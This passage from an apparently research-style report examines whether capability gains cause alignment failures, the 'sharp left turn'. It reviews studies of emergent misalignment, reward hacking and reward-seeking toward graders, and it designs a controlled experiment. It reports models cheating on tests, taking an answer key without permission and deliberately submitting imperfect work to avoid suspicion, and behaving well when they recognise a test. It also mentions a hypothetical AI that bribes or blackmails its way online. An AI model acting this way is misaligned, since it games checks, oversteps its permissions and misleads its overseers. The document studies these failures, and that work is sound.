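Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if another model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100, and a cutoff of this kind can make a gradual decline look abrupt. Nadaf used a continuous measure instead. Each test question came with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, and the measure was

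margin = average log-probability of the misaligned answers − average log-probability of the aligned answers

The first update of fine-tuning on insecure code moved this margin toward misalignment. On 69% of 75 test questions, it moved the margin further in that direction than the first update on the same code presented as educational. The size of this initial shift on each question predicted how far the question's margin would move in training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. This relationship was in place by step 20 and had hardly changed by step 375, so these runs showed no long plateau followed by a sudden jump.

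The finding is less useful as a warning than it sounds. Insecure and educational code pushed the margin in the same direction, and the difference between them was only about 7% of that shared push. A first update on harmless chat also pushed the margin in that direction. The first step mostly predicted how easily each question's margin moves under any fine-tuning. The models' written answers also did not reproduce the original effect, since models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code.

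Nadaf's other experiments support the idea of a character that exists before fine-tuning. They used a small set of internal directions, extracted by having the original model read the same text attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so it may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning.

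The spread of the misalignment is fairly predictable too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the more distant questions drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation looks stronger than it would for single questions because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer with the best result.

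A predictable change can still be sudden. In grokking, for example, the delay is roughly predictable, but the jump at the end of it is sudden. The result is still evidence against a model's whole character switching at once, because the misalignment was concentrated on questions that resembled the training data. Format also mattered, since rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average even though the content was the same.

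A monitor designed to catch one kind of misalignment could miss another. Li, Dai and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice changed models in very similar internal directions (cosine similarity 0.77), while the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model misaligned by medical advice made its misalignment worse.

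Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways. A smooth change in the overall rate during training could therefore hide an abrupt change in one behavior, such as deception, if others were falling or rising slowly at the same time.

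### Learning to cheat

In these experiments, researchers trained the model to imitate bad answers, and it gained no useful skill. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is a closer parallel to the sharp left turn. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks like those a company uses to train its commercial models. As the model learned to cheat on the tasks, it also became more misaligned in unrelated situations.

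Of all the published results, this is the closest to a new skill and a broad alignment failure appearing together. However, the skill was itself misbehavior. A model that learns to fool a test gains some skill at exploiting tests, but it also repeatedly practices being the kind of AI that cheats. If the persona explanation is right, that practice could cause the wider misalignment even if the cheating took no skill.

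Researchers can partly test whether the ability to find exploits causes the wider misalignment by telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer goes against what its developers appear to want. If the ability to find exploits caused the misalignment, this permission should make little difference. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it partly reduces the misalignment, and Jose and Stastny's experiment with reward hacking gave a similar result.

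OpenAI found the same kind of spread when it rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong information or writing vulnerable code. The effect was strongest in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause emergent misalignment without any examples to copy. But the reward was again for bad behavior, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if a model became more capable through harmless training.

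### Models that work for the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, where a model cheats, from reward-seeking, where it cares about reward. A boat in a video game that spins in circles because this scores points is reward hacking, but it needs no notion of reward to do so. A coding model that could rig its tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice is only reward-seeking. Its behavior looks perfectly aligned, and would stay that way as long as it expected the grader to notice. Soares worries about this kind of shallow alignment property.

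Højmark and colleagues devised a way to detect it. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on about 9,200 synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how any AI behaves, so the model has nothing to imitate. The researchers then compared how often the copies used double quotation marks:

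gap = log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers them − log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers single quotes

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To test the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three questions of style, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against European law, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This comparison helps test whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, in which case they should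 have become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

In another, higher-stakes test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
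| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The early checkpoint broke it less often after reading either set of documents, possibly because both sets contain a lot of text about honesty. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than the percentages.

This test compared only two checkpoints, so it cannot show whether the change was sudden. The coding tests cover more of the run, and the change there looks gradual on average, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Explicit talk about graders would have been a poor indicator of the change, since it appeared in 30% to 32% of transcripts for both o3 checkpoints on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

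Højmark and colleagues expect a model that understands its own situation better to discover reward-seeking more easily. If they are right, a gain in capability would change what the model works toward, which is a version of the causal link in the sharp left turn. This remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the model's understanding separately from the amount of reinforcement learning. The o3 run also had no safety training, so the model had little trained honesty to lose.

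The trend may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, to produce the effect. Training a model specifically to cheat has a much clearer effect. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

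Reward-seeking might also explain an apparent contradiction. In OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining, reinforcement learning without safety training improved scores on nearly every chat test of alignment. In the o3 run, similar training made the model more willing to side with the grader against its developers. The same model could show both results, because a model that tries to satisfy graders will do well on a test that obviously rewards good behavior.

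### How a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This could help explain why training on mathematics and code would make a model seek high scores from its grader.

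As a simplified example, suppose training reinforces 1,000 of a model's successes, spread evenly across its tasks. A habit that helps with only one task can be reinforced up to 100 times if there are ten tasks, but only ten times if there are 100. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, so it can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case.

According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, how common a pattern of thinking becomes depends on whether it leads to behavior that training reinforces and on how likely it was before training. *Physics of RL* combines these ideas in a toy model. In this model, enough variety in the training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The amount of variety needed follows a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer,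 that amount grows by roughly the same factor.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its standard form,

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/E[w] + E[w × Δz]/E[w]

For a language model, z can be the strength of the trait in a response, w the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability, and Δz the change in the trait within the response. The first term, selection, is the same ratio that appears in Cho and colleagues' theorem about safety. It is positive whenever responses with the trait tend to earn more reward. The trait can spread without helping to earn that reward if it tends to accompany correct answers, as a gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one.

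The researchers tested the equation by training a model with reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics for 20 steps. They tracked three features of its internal activity and fixed each response's score for the trait, so only selection could change the average. The direction each feature moved was associated with whether it initially went with correct answers, although the size and path of the change differed. The features leveled off early, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. An alignment-related trait that behaved this way would finish changing before the model gained most of the skill, so an experimenter looking for a simultaneous jump in both could miss a real connection.

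Steady selection pressure can also produce a rise that looks sudden. Suppose that reward-seeking starts in 0.1% of responses and that its odds double every 50 training steps. It would appear in about 3% of responses after 250 steps, 51% after 500, and 97% after 750. The percentage rises slowly and then steeply even though the pressure is constant. On the log-odds scale that Højmark and colleagues use, the same rise is a straight line. A sudden rise in misaligned behavior therefore does not by itself show that anything new happened in the model at that moment.

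### Successive frontier models

The models released in 2025 and 2026 offer a natural experiment, since each was generally more capable than the one before. If capability gains damage alignment, successive models should do worse on the same alignment tests. AI companies publish some of the relevant evidence in system cards, their reports on how they tested each model.

Højmark and colleagues collected several findings from these cards and from outside evaluations:

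| Model | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Early in training, it speculated about what a grader would check. Its internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. |
| Claude Mythos | It got hold of an answer key without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. |
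| Claude Fable 5 | Its internal activity distinguished training environments that were easier to cheat in from those that were harder. This distinction grew during training. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. |

Only the last of these compares models on a common scale, and it suggests that one kind of misbehavior was worse in a newer model. The others describe single incidents or changes within one model's training. Højmark and colleagues were also looking for examples of reward-seeking, so their selection leaves out any tests on which newer models improved. The table therefore doesn't establish a trend across model generations.

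METR's result could reflect a greater ability to cheat, a greater willingness to cheat, or both. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, which takes considerable skill. An older model might have been just as willing to cheat but unable to find a way. But METR can count only the cheating it detects, and a more capable model may be better at hiding it.

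Companies also change their safety training from one model to the next, which makes the comparison harder. An alignment score may improve because better safety training outweighed the damage from a capability gain. It may get worse because the company trained less for that property, or because the new reinforcement learning environments were easier to cheat in. The o3 checkpoints avoid part of this problem because they come from a single run without safety training, but the lack of safety training also means they cannot show how the released o3 would behave.

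Awareness of being tested may be the hardest problem. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. If one model recognizes 20% of alignment tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, its measured rate of misbehavior is 8%. If its successor recognizes 70% of the tests and misbehaves in 20% of the rest, the measured rate falls to 6%, even though the successor misbehaves twice as often in tests it doesn't recognize.

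## Designing an experiment that would count

Successive frontier models differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of a capability gain. A controlled experiment could isolate it, but only if researchers rule out more ordinary explanations for an alignment failure that coincides with the gain. Meeting seven requirements would rule out most of these explanations.

| Requirement | False conclusion it prevents |
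|---|---|
| Before the gain, the model keeps the alignment property on new kinds of task | The gain destroyed a property that the model never really had |
| The gain appears on a continuous measure and in subjects outside the training | A scoring threshold or one narrow skill was a leap in general ability |
| Nothing in the training rewards misbehavior | Greater capability caused what the rewards taught directly |
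| Researchers measure capability and alignment at the same checkpoints | Two changes that happened at different times were a single event |
| A comparison group reaches the same capability gradually | Suddenness caused a loss that any route to that capability would have caused |
| The failing model competently pursues something else | A confused model was a misaligned one |
| Researchers fix their thresholds in advance | A chance fluctuation confirmed the theory |

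### Establishing the property first

A high score on examples like those in the training data does not show that a model will follow a rule elsewhere. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers in a box, using only mathematics problems. It then boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. A second version, trained with the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box" added to every answer, boxed 94.5%. A researcher who tested only mathematics could easily have thought that both versions had learned the same rule.

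Researchers have to test directly whether a rule transfers, using kinds of task that its training examples left out, because the training recipe doesn't reliably predict transfer. When de la Fuente and Conmy replaced the stated policy with a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes, the model still boxed 62.5% of the other answers, and they have no explanation for this.

They also need to know what the rule depends on. The boxing model seems to write the policy and then act consistently with it. If a capability gain changed how the model reasons so that it no longer wrote this reminder, the rule would fail for a trivial reason. De la Fuente and Conmy found that boxing still transferred well when the policy sentence appeared at varying positions in the training answers, which makes the rule less dependent on one opening phrase.

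*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism should reliably show the intended behavior, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and internal activity. It notes that two well-known sets of models built to study emergent misalignment came with measurements of the behavior but no report on whether the models' reasoning or internal activity still looked natural.

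Preserving the model's general abilities is especially important in this experiment, because if the model loses an ability and later recovers it, the recovery can look like a new gain. How much ability the model loses depends partly on which model writes the training examples. De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the model being trained rewrite the same set of answers to bring out a trait, such as concern for animals. The trained model kept more of its ability in science when it wrote the reasoning itself, but it learned the trait less strongly. Self-written examples are probably the better choice for a sharp left turn experiment, even if the model needs more of them.

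### Recognizing the gain and the failure

New questions in a familiar subject do not show that a gain is broad. When Domingues and colleagues compare fine-tuned models across subjects, they sensibly exclude a model's science score if its fine-tuning data included science. A researcher who trained a model on programming puzzles could use other programming tests to measure the gain, but would need tests in subjects such as law or biology to measure its breadth.

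It is harder to confirm that the training rewards no misbehavior, because a reward can teach a bad habit that nobody intended. Suppose half of all answers succeed and one successful answer in 1,000 breaks the rule. A run the size of Sun and colleagues', with 768 answers per step, would then reward about 380 violations over 1,000 steps. Reading 300 rewarded answers and finding no violations would rule out only rates above about 1%. It is safer to design training tasks that offer no opportunity to break the rule.

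The alignment tests should begin well before the expected jump, since a trait can finish changing before most of the new skill arrives. They should also use the same saved copies of the model as the capability tests. Li and colleagues did this, tracking exam scores and harmful compliance through the same training runs. In its study of alignment midtraining, OpenAI tracked alignment scores through reinforcement learning but reported capability only for the finished models, so readers can't compare the timing of the two changes.

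Researchers can separate competence from confusion by counting them as different outcomes. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Experiments on language models need a similar distinction. To exclude gibberish, Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if the grading model also gave it more than 50 out of 100 for coherence.

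A coherence score does not catch every case. Some tests for deception or hallucination mark an answer as misaligned when it differs from a reference answer, so a model that has only become less capable can look less honest. Domingues and colleagues therefore flag any fine-tuned model whose capability score is more than five percentage points below that of its base model. Repeatedly choosing the same wrong option also suggests a systematic error, which Hägele and colleagues count as bias.

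Changing the model's incentives gives more direct evidence. In OpenAI's honesty test, a late checkpoint of o3 was much more likely to break a promise when it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A confused model would have no reason to change its behavior this way.

Researchers should write down before training what will count as a jump in capability, an alignment failure and equal capability. Otherwise they have too many ways to find what they expect. If they run ten independent alignment tests on a model that has not changed, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

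### The difference between two arms

Suppose that researchers take copies of one aligned model and train them to the same final capability, some suddenly and some gradually. Each group is called an arm of the experiment. The role of suddenness is then

effect of suddenness = change in alignment in the abrupt arm − change in alignment in the gradual arm

The experiment compares how much alignment changes in each arm between the shared starting point and the checkpoint where the model reaches the agreed level of capability. If compliance with a rule falls from 95% to 55% in the abrupt arm and from 95% to 85% in the gradual arm, the effect is −40 − (−10), or −30 percentage points.

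If compliance falls to 55% in both arms, the effect is zero, but the result would not be reassuring, because the models in both arms would have gained a capability and lost an alignment property. This would support the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which does not require a sudden gain, but not the idea that the speed of the gain causes the failure.

If the models in both arms lose the rule, the cause might be the amount of training rather than what they learned. A third arm can test this by changing the model just as much without teaching it a new skill, perhaps by rewarding shorter answers. Researchers can measure the change with KL divergence, which has predicted forgetting in other experiments. If the model keeps the rule in this arm but loses it in the other two, the new skill is the more likely cause.

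The arms have to match in capability, and they will often differ in training time as a result. OpenAI's study of beneficial traits matched computing power instead, which was the right choice for finding out what the trait data added. In a sharp left turn experiment, equal computing power could leave one arm on its plateau when the other had mastered the task, so researchers would be comparing unskilled models with skilled ones. Matching capability avoids this, but if the abrupt arm takes twice as many steps, the extra training could also explain any difference. Measuring how far each model has moved from its starting point would show how serious this problem is.

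### A worked example

Suppose researchers try to meet these requirements with a small language model, of perhaps 1.5 billion parameters, that can open files by naming them. They teach it never to open a file marked private without asking the owner. The training examples, which the model wrote itself, cover office tasks such as summarizing notes and sorting lists. The reason for the rule appears at varying positions in the answers. The researchers continue only if the model follows the rule in at least 95% of tests on other kinds of tasks.

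The new skill is tracking swaps. Each problem describes a row of cups with a different coin under each, followed by a list of swaps, and the model has to say where every coin ends up. Huang and colleagues worked out how the spacing of difficulty levels makes progress gradual or sudden on a related but more complex task. The gradual arm trains on lists of 5, 9, 15 and 25 swaps, and the abrupt arm only on lists of 5 and 25. The model earns a reward only if it places every coin correctly. No private files appear during this training, so breaking the rule can't earn a reward.

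Experimenters would need pilot runs to find a gap between the short and long lists that delays learning without preventing it. When Huang and colleagues trained a small network on lists of 5 and 35 operations, it made no progress on the long ones, and an arm that never improves can't be compared at equal capability.

At each checkpoint, the researchers record the share of coins that the model places correctly, which can rise smoothly even if fully correct answers appear suddenly. They also test whether the model has improved at following characters from room to room in a story or tracing the value of a variable in a program. If it has not, the model has gained only a narrow skill, whether or not it still follows the rule.

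The rule test has two versions. In one, the private file contains only a copy of the list, so opening it is useless. In the other, one swap appears only in the private file. A model can then solve the problem by opening the file, while a model that obeys the rule has to ask for permission or report that the list is incomplete. Test results do not feed back into training, so breaking the rule helps the model solve the problem but earns no extra reward.

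The file contains a missing swap because that is useful only to a model that can follow the rest of the list. Learning to follow the list therefore gives the model a reason to break the rule. Soares and Yudkowsky expect greater capability to have this effect. If the file contained the final answer instead, the weakest model would have the strongest reason to break the rule, and that reason would weaken as the model learned to solve the problems alone.

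Five-swap lists provide a check before the gain, because the model could already follow them and use the missing swap. At that stage, the model should leave the private file closed. If it breaks the rule after the gain but only on long lists, its obedience was shallow in Soares's sense and never covered the new situation. If it starts breaking the rule on short lists too, the training has damaged a disposition it had.

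### Reading the possible results

| Where the rule fails | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| In neither arm | The new skill did not override the rule, even when breaking it would have helped |
| Equally in both arms, whether or not breaking the rule helps | Training eroded the rule, and the third arm shows whether learning a new skill was necessary |
| Equally in both arms, but only when breaking the rule helps | The new skill weakened the rule by giving the model a use for breaking it, and suddenness made no difference |
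| More in the abrupt arm, whether or not breaking the rule helps | Sudden learning disrupted the rule, with no sign that incentives mattered |
| More in the abrupt arm, but only when breaking the rule helps | Suddenness and incentives both contributed, as in the full sharp left turn |
| More in the gradual arm | Suddenness was not the cause, and something about the gradual route did more damage |

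If the model never opens the private file, the researchers should check whether the rule is the reason. The model might not realize that the file would help, or it might make no effort to solve a problem with a missing line. The researchers can find out by giving it permission to open the file. If it then opens the file, inserts the missing swap and answers correctly, it was able to exploit the file and the rule was stopping it. If it ignores the file even with permission, its earlier obedience is very weak evidence that the rule restrained it.

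The version of the test with useless copies of the private files helps identify competent failure. If a model opens private files only when they contain a missing swap, and then uses the swap correctly, it is breaking the rule for a purpose. If it opens the useless copies just as often, it has probably forgotten the rule.

The result in the fifth row of the table would attract the most attention, but it would still have an alternative explanation. Models that learn from widely spaced problems may learn a different solution from those that learn step by step, and that solution might interfere with the rule however quickly it formed. The researchers could test this by producing the jump another way, such as with the partial-credit warm-up that Sun and colleagues used. If the rule failed in both kinds of abrupt run, the spacing of the problems would be a less likely cause.

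### How many runs it would take

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different dispositions, so it makes sense to count each run as one data point. Testing one model on thousands more questions measures that model more precisely but doesn't show what the next run would produce.

Suppose that a run counts as a collapse if compliance falls below 50%, and that collapses occur in 60% of abrupt runs and 20% of gradual ones. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each arm:

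n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.2 and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. The formula gives about 23 runs per arm, with roughly 14 collapses expected in one arm and 5 in the other. If compliance drops by 90 percentage points in a collapse and stays the same otherwise, suddenness lowers compliance by 36 points on average.

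Five runs per arm would be too few. The same rates would typically produce three collapses in one arm and one in the other. If the arms were equally prone to collapse and four of the ten runs collapsed, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. Smaller effects would take many more runs to detect, with about 82 per arm needed to tell 40% from 20%.

The third arm brings the total for the larger effect to 69 runs, which is realistic for a small model and a short task. But at the scale of Sun and colleagues' main experiment, even two arms of 23 runs each would occupy their 16 chips for about four and a half months.

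### How existing studies score

The entries in the next table are judgments about how much each study can help answer the question in this report. Most of the studies were designed to answer other questions, so a low score is not a criticism. The table omits whether thresholds were fixed in advance, because a paper's results rarely show when the researchers chose them.

| Study | Property transferred first | Broad gain on a continuous measure | Misbehavior unrewarded | Same checkpoints | Gradual arm of equal capability | Competent failure |
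|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: sudden gains on programming puzzles | Not measured | Partly | Yes | No | No | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues: spacing of difficulty levels | Not measured | No | Yes | No | Partly | Not measured |
| Langosco and colleagues: CoinRun | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues: altered text, no harmful examples | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
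| Cho and colleagues: reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Not measured |
| Tice and colleagues: documents about aligned AIs | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Not measured |
| OpenAI: such documents, then reasoning training | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| de la Fuente and Conmy: harmless training after alignment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
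| Rao and colleagues: risky financial advice | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |

A "yes" for unrewarded misbehavior means only that the researchers did not set out to teach misbehavior. They may not have checked every rewarded answer for it.

The gradual-arm column has the fewest entries. Huang and colleagues compared close and wide spacing, but the models with wide spacing never caught up on the hardest problems, so the two groups can't be compared at equal capability.

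Neither of the two studies that clearly show that a property transferred beforehand involved a new capability. Tice and colleagues did not follow their documents with training that made the model much more capable, and de la Fuente and Conmy's later training only restored an ability. Sun and colleagues found a striking capability gain but did not measure alignment.

Studies of emergent misalignment fail at a more basic level because the training itself teaches bad behavior. This applies to the experiments by Rao and colleagues and by Li, Dai and colleagues, and to the reward-hacking experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

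The studies have complementary gaps, so the missing experiment is less daunting than the table suggests. A team could install a rule with de la Fuente and Conmy's methods, produce the gain with Huang and colleagues' spacing, and test both throughout training as Li and colleagues did. The comparison at equal capability and the number of runs would be new.

### Whether a weak model can stand in for a dangerous one

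Even if a team ran the experiment well and the rule survived in every run, Soares would have little reason to change his mind. In a footnote to his 2022 post, he says he is not reassured when a model answers moral questions well. He compares this to chimps learning from human cues more easily than squirrels do. If both animals became much more intelligent, that ease of learning would not make the chimps more likely to give up their hunger drive once they understood genetic fitness.

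Soares also expects AI systems to score better on measures of alignment before the turn, which he thinks will create a false sense of security. OpenAI reports substantial gains on its measures of beneficial traits from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. An optimist would also have predicted these gains, so they can't settle the disagreement.

He anticipated the complaint that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He answers that he is listing things that would not count as evidence against him, not promising to ignore whatever turns up. He admits to an "inconvenient property" of his view, that people who doubt it now will probably doubt it until it is too late, because most of the early warning he expects has already arrived. A full superintelligence that never took a sharp left turn would convince him that he was wrong, but too late to affect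 what he works on. Some capability thresholds might change his mind sooner, but he can only hope to recognize them when he sees them.

Soares can reasonably say in advance what he would dismiss, but experimenters can't design a test around a threshold that he can only recognize afterward. His explanation of why alignment would fail is easier to test than his forecast. The swap experiment includes a rule the model was trained to follow and a new skill that gives it a reason to break that rule. If the model still followed the rule, someone who holds Soares's view would have to say what was missing, which might be lasting goals, knowledge of being an AI in training, or a realistic chance of success. Researchers could then add some of these to the next experiment, and each null result would narrow the claim even if none refuted it.

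The Alignment Forum page on the sharp left turn lists two essays from 2022 that give more direct reasons to study weak systems. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Adam Jermyn asks how capable systems will be when alignment first fails badly. If it fails in weak systems, nobody is in much danger, and researchers get several attempts to understand the failure. If it fails only in systems already better than people at research, those systems can help solve the problem while they are still aligned. The worst case is in between, near human level, where a failing system is dangerous and researchers have had neither practice with earlier failures nor help from more capable systems.

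Jermyn concludes that researchers should try to make some alignment failures happen earlier, when they do little harm, by putting weak models in environments that encourage such failures. He adds that capabilities are partly separable. Models with the same research ability may be more or less dangerous depending on how well they deal with people or make robust plans. An experimenter could therefore push a harmless skill quite far, but not indefinitely, because many abilities improve together, and Jermyn expects that a model that was extremely good at research could learn whatever else it needed.

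Commenters on his essay disagreed about how capable the systems in such experiments could safely be. One argued that people could contain even human-level agents by training them in simulations where they never learned that computers or laboratories exist. The reply was that developers would in practice train their systems on enormous amounts of modern text, and that such a system might persuade, bribe or blackmail someone into connecting it to the internet. The reply has held up better on this point, since today's leading models do learn from such text. The cleanest experiments are therefore likely to use systems far less capable than those that worry Soares.

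Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argue in *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming* that researchers might be able to detect a failure before it happens. They point to BIG-Bench tasks where accuracy jumped as models grew, while the probability the models gave the right answer rose smoothly. If dangerous behavior develops in the same way, researchers could track the probability that a model gives a deceptive or power-seeking answer long before it gives one. After criticism, the post clarified that this might show whether a behavior is coming, but not exactly when.

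Critics raised two good objections. One critic asked what probability marks the point just before a jump, and noted that the evidence covered only tasks on which accuracy had jumped. A smooth rise in probability does not identify the dangerous cases if it also occurs on tasks where accuracy never improves. Another critic pointed out that a worrying answer can become more probable just because the model is getting better at writing coherent answers of all kinds. In Wei and colleagues' data on emergent abilities, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together until the models were quite large.

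Tracking a margin between misaligned and aligned answers, as Nadaf did, is a fairly simple solution to the second problem. Predicting the timing is harder. Caballero, who fits curves to the performance of growing models, says that if the next break in a curve is sharp enough, no one can predict its timing from the earlier data. Even when prediction is possible, he adds, it takes a very large number of random seeds. Nanda expects sudden changes to matter a great deal, and is unsure whether a behavior like deception would depend on one circuit or many.

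These arguments rebut the claim that we can learn nothing from weak systems, but not Yudkowsky's narrower objection that the behavior of a system with no chance of defeating its developers doesn't show what it would do if it had a chance. The model in the swap experiment also chooses among options that the researchers wrote, whereas Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, is concerned about systems that discover their own options over a long period. A failure in the small model would show that the mechanism exists, but finding no failure would show much less.

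Running the same experiment at several model sizes would narrow this gap somewhat. If the rule held in the smallest models and failed more often in each larger one, developers would have a reason to act before they reached a dangerous scale. If it held equally well at every size, that would be better evidence than a single null result, but by Caballero's argument there could still be a sharp break just beyond the largest model tested.
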